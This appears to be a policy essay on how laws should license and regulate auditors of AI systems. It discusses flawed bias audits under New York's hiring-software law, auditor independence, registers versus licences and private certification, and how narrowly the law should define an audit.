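If the law requires an audit but not a competent auditor, companies can buy the cheapest report that meets the requirement. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, describes an evaluator who helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

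Some audits in New York were worse. Auditors there may use invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits like these would find no bias in almost any software. Other reports contained arithmetic errors. One auditor graded tools as "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

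The city requires auditors to be independent, but people disagreed about what that meant. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, arguing that another department counted as independent. Some interviewees thought an auditor could also advise a client on reducing bias, and one said working closely with clients made the audit better because it improved their data. Others thought anyone who gave advice was no longer an auditor. A licensing body would have to settle this, and financial auditing offers a clear precedent for keeping auditing and advising separate.

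These examples make a strong case for some minimum qualification. But a regulator that can't recognise a bad audit will struggle to decide who should get a licence. New York's department, for instance, found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found 17. Regulators may need to train their own staff before they license auditors.

### Registers, licences and private certificates

Registration is the lightest form of control. An auditor gives the state its details and goes on a list. The state then knows whom to contact if something goes wrong, and if the law allowed it, a regulator could remove an auditor who published false results. But registration is not evidence of skill, and auditors may advertise it as if it were.

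To license an auditor, the state must first assess it. California's IVO designation works partly like this, although companies don't have to use an IVO. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The second ground is useful because tests may become too easy for new models within a year.

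Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation firms, want evaluators to prove their skills through independent proficiency tests. Such a test could be quite realistic for a compliance review. The examiner could give each candidate the records of an imaginary AI company with ten hidden breaches, then count how many the candidate found and how many they reported that weren't there.

The main danger of licensing is that it shuts out capable auditors. Kalkar and colleagues point out that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them work at the frontier companies. If a licence required experience of frontier models, most successful applicants would have worked for or with the companies they would audit. Licensing could also hinder journalists and academics if "audit" covered unpaid work that nobody had commissioned. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version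 of SB 813 refers to audits conducted "on behalf of a third party", wording that would not cover a reporter investigating alone. Any licensing law should include a similar limit.

Private certification, such as AIUC-1, does not involve the state. AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, not the people who test them. The joint offering with the accountants' institute partly addresses this, because licensed accountants perform SOC 2 examinations. Desai thinks it is a promising step but warns that better methods don't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence. A private body can revise its standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and corporate customers can demand the certificate without anyone's permission, but the certificate doesn't show whether a developer kept its own promises.

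Licensing auditors of frontier developers seems worth the trouble because there are few audits, each matters a great deal, and a careless auditor could leak dangerous information. For the thousands of employers who use hiring software, a register of auditors with spot checks of the published audits might achieve nearly as much at a lower cost.

### How tightly should the law define an audit?

In 2021 Cathy O'Neil feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly, and in New York they did. The required audit covers race and sex but not age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so they often reported nothing about Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. CDT suggests that the law's narrow scope kept it from changing employers' behaviour much.

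The task is narrow enough for software to do much of it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply with the law. They also found problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. Eticas would benefit from a law that required broader audits, but *Auditing the Audits*, by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities who do not sell audits, reached similar conclusions.

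Yet the same law is too vague elsewhere. Cen and Alur note that it leaves auditors to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York could have set rules about data and independence that stayed the same for years, but it left those open and fixed the formula, which may need to change.

Frontier audits could be too narrow in another way, because the Illinois act and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus neglects more common harms, and that the need for verification depends on how people use a model. The same model might draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use needs an outside check. Kalkar and colleagues would gain business from broader audits, but they identify a real gap. A developer could break a public promise about privacy or discrimination, and an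 auditor looking only at catastrophic risk would have no reason to notice.

Who does the audits also affects what counts as an audit. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied British and European laws on online platforms. They fear that traditional audit firms will standardise the work to suit themselves and dilute it through subcontracting and tight deadlines, so that the more ambitious methods developed by researchers disappear. They based this prediction on the laws, the firms' advertised services and what companies told regulators. As one safeguard, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms without being the platforms' auditors. An AI law could give academics similar access alongside licensed audits.

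Lawmakers could use the statute to set the rules that seldom change, such as who is covered, what independence means, what access auditors get and what companies must publish. A public body could revise the tests as methods improve. Gerchick and colleagues recommend several rules that could go in the statute. Employers would send every audit to the regulator in a standard format, the regulator would publish them all in one place, and nobody could overwrite an old audit with a new one. If New York had done this in 2023, the 155 students could have checked all 391 employers in an afternoon. The law would also have had to require employers to declare any exemption they claimed, because the students still couldn't have told how many employers without a published audit were exempt.
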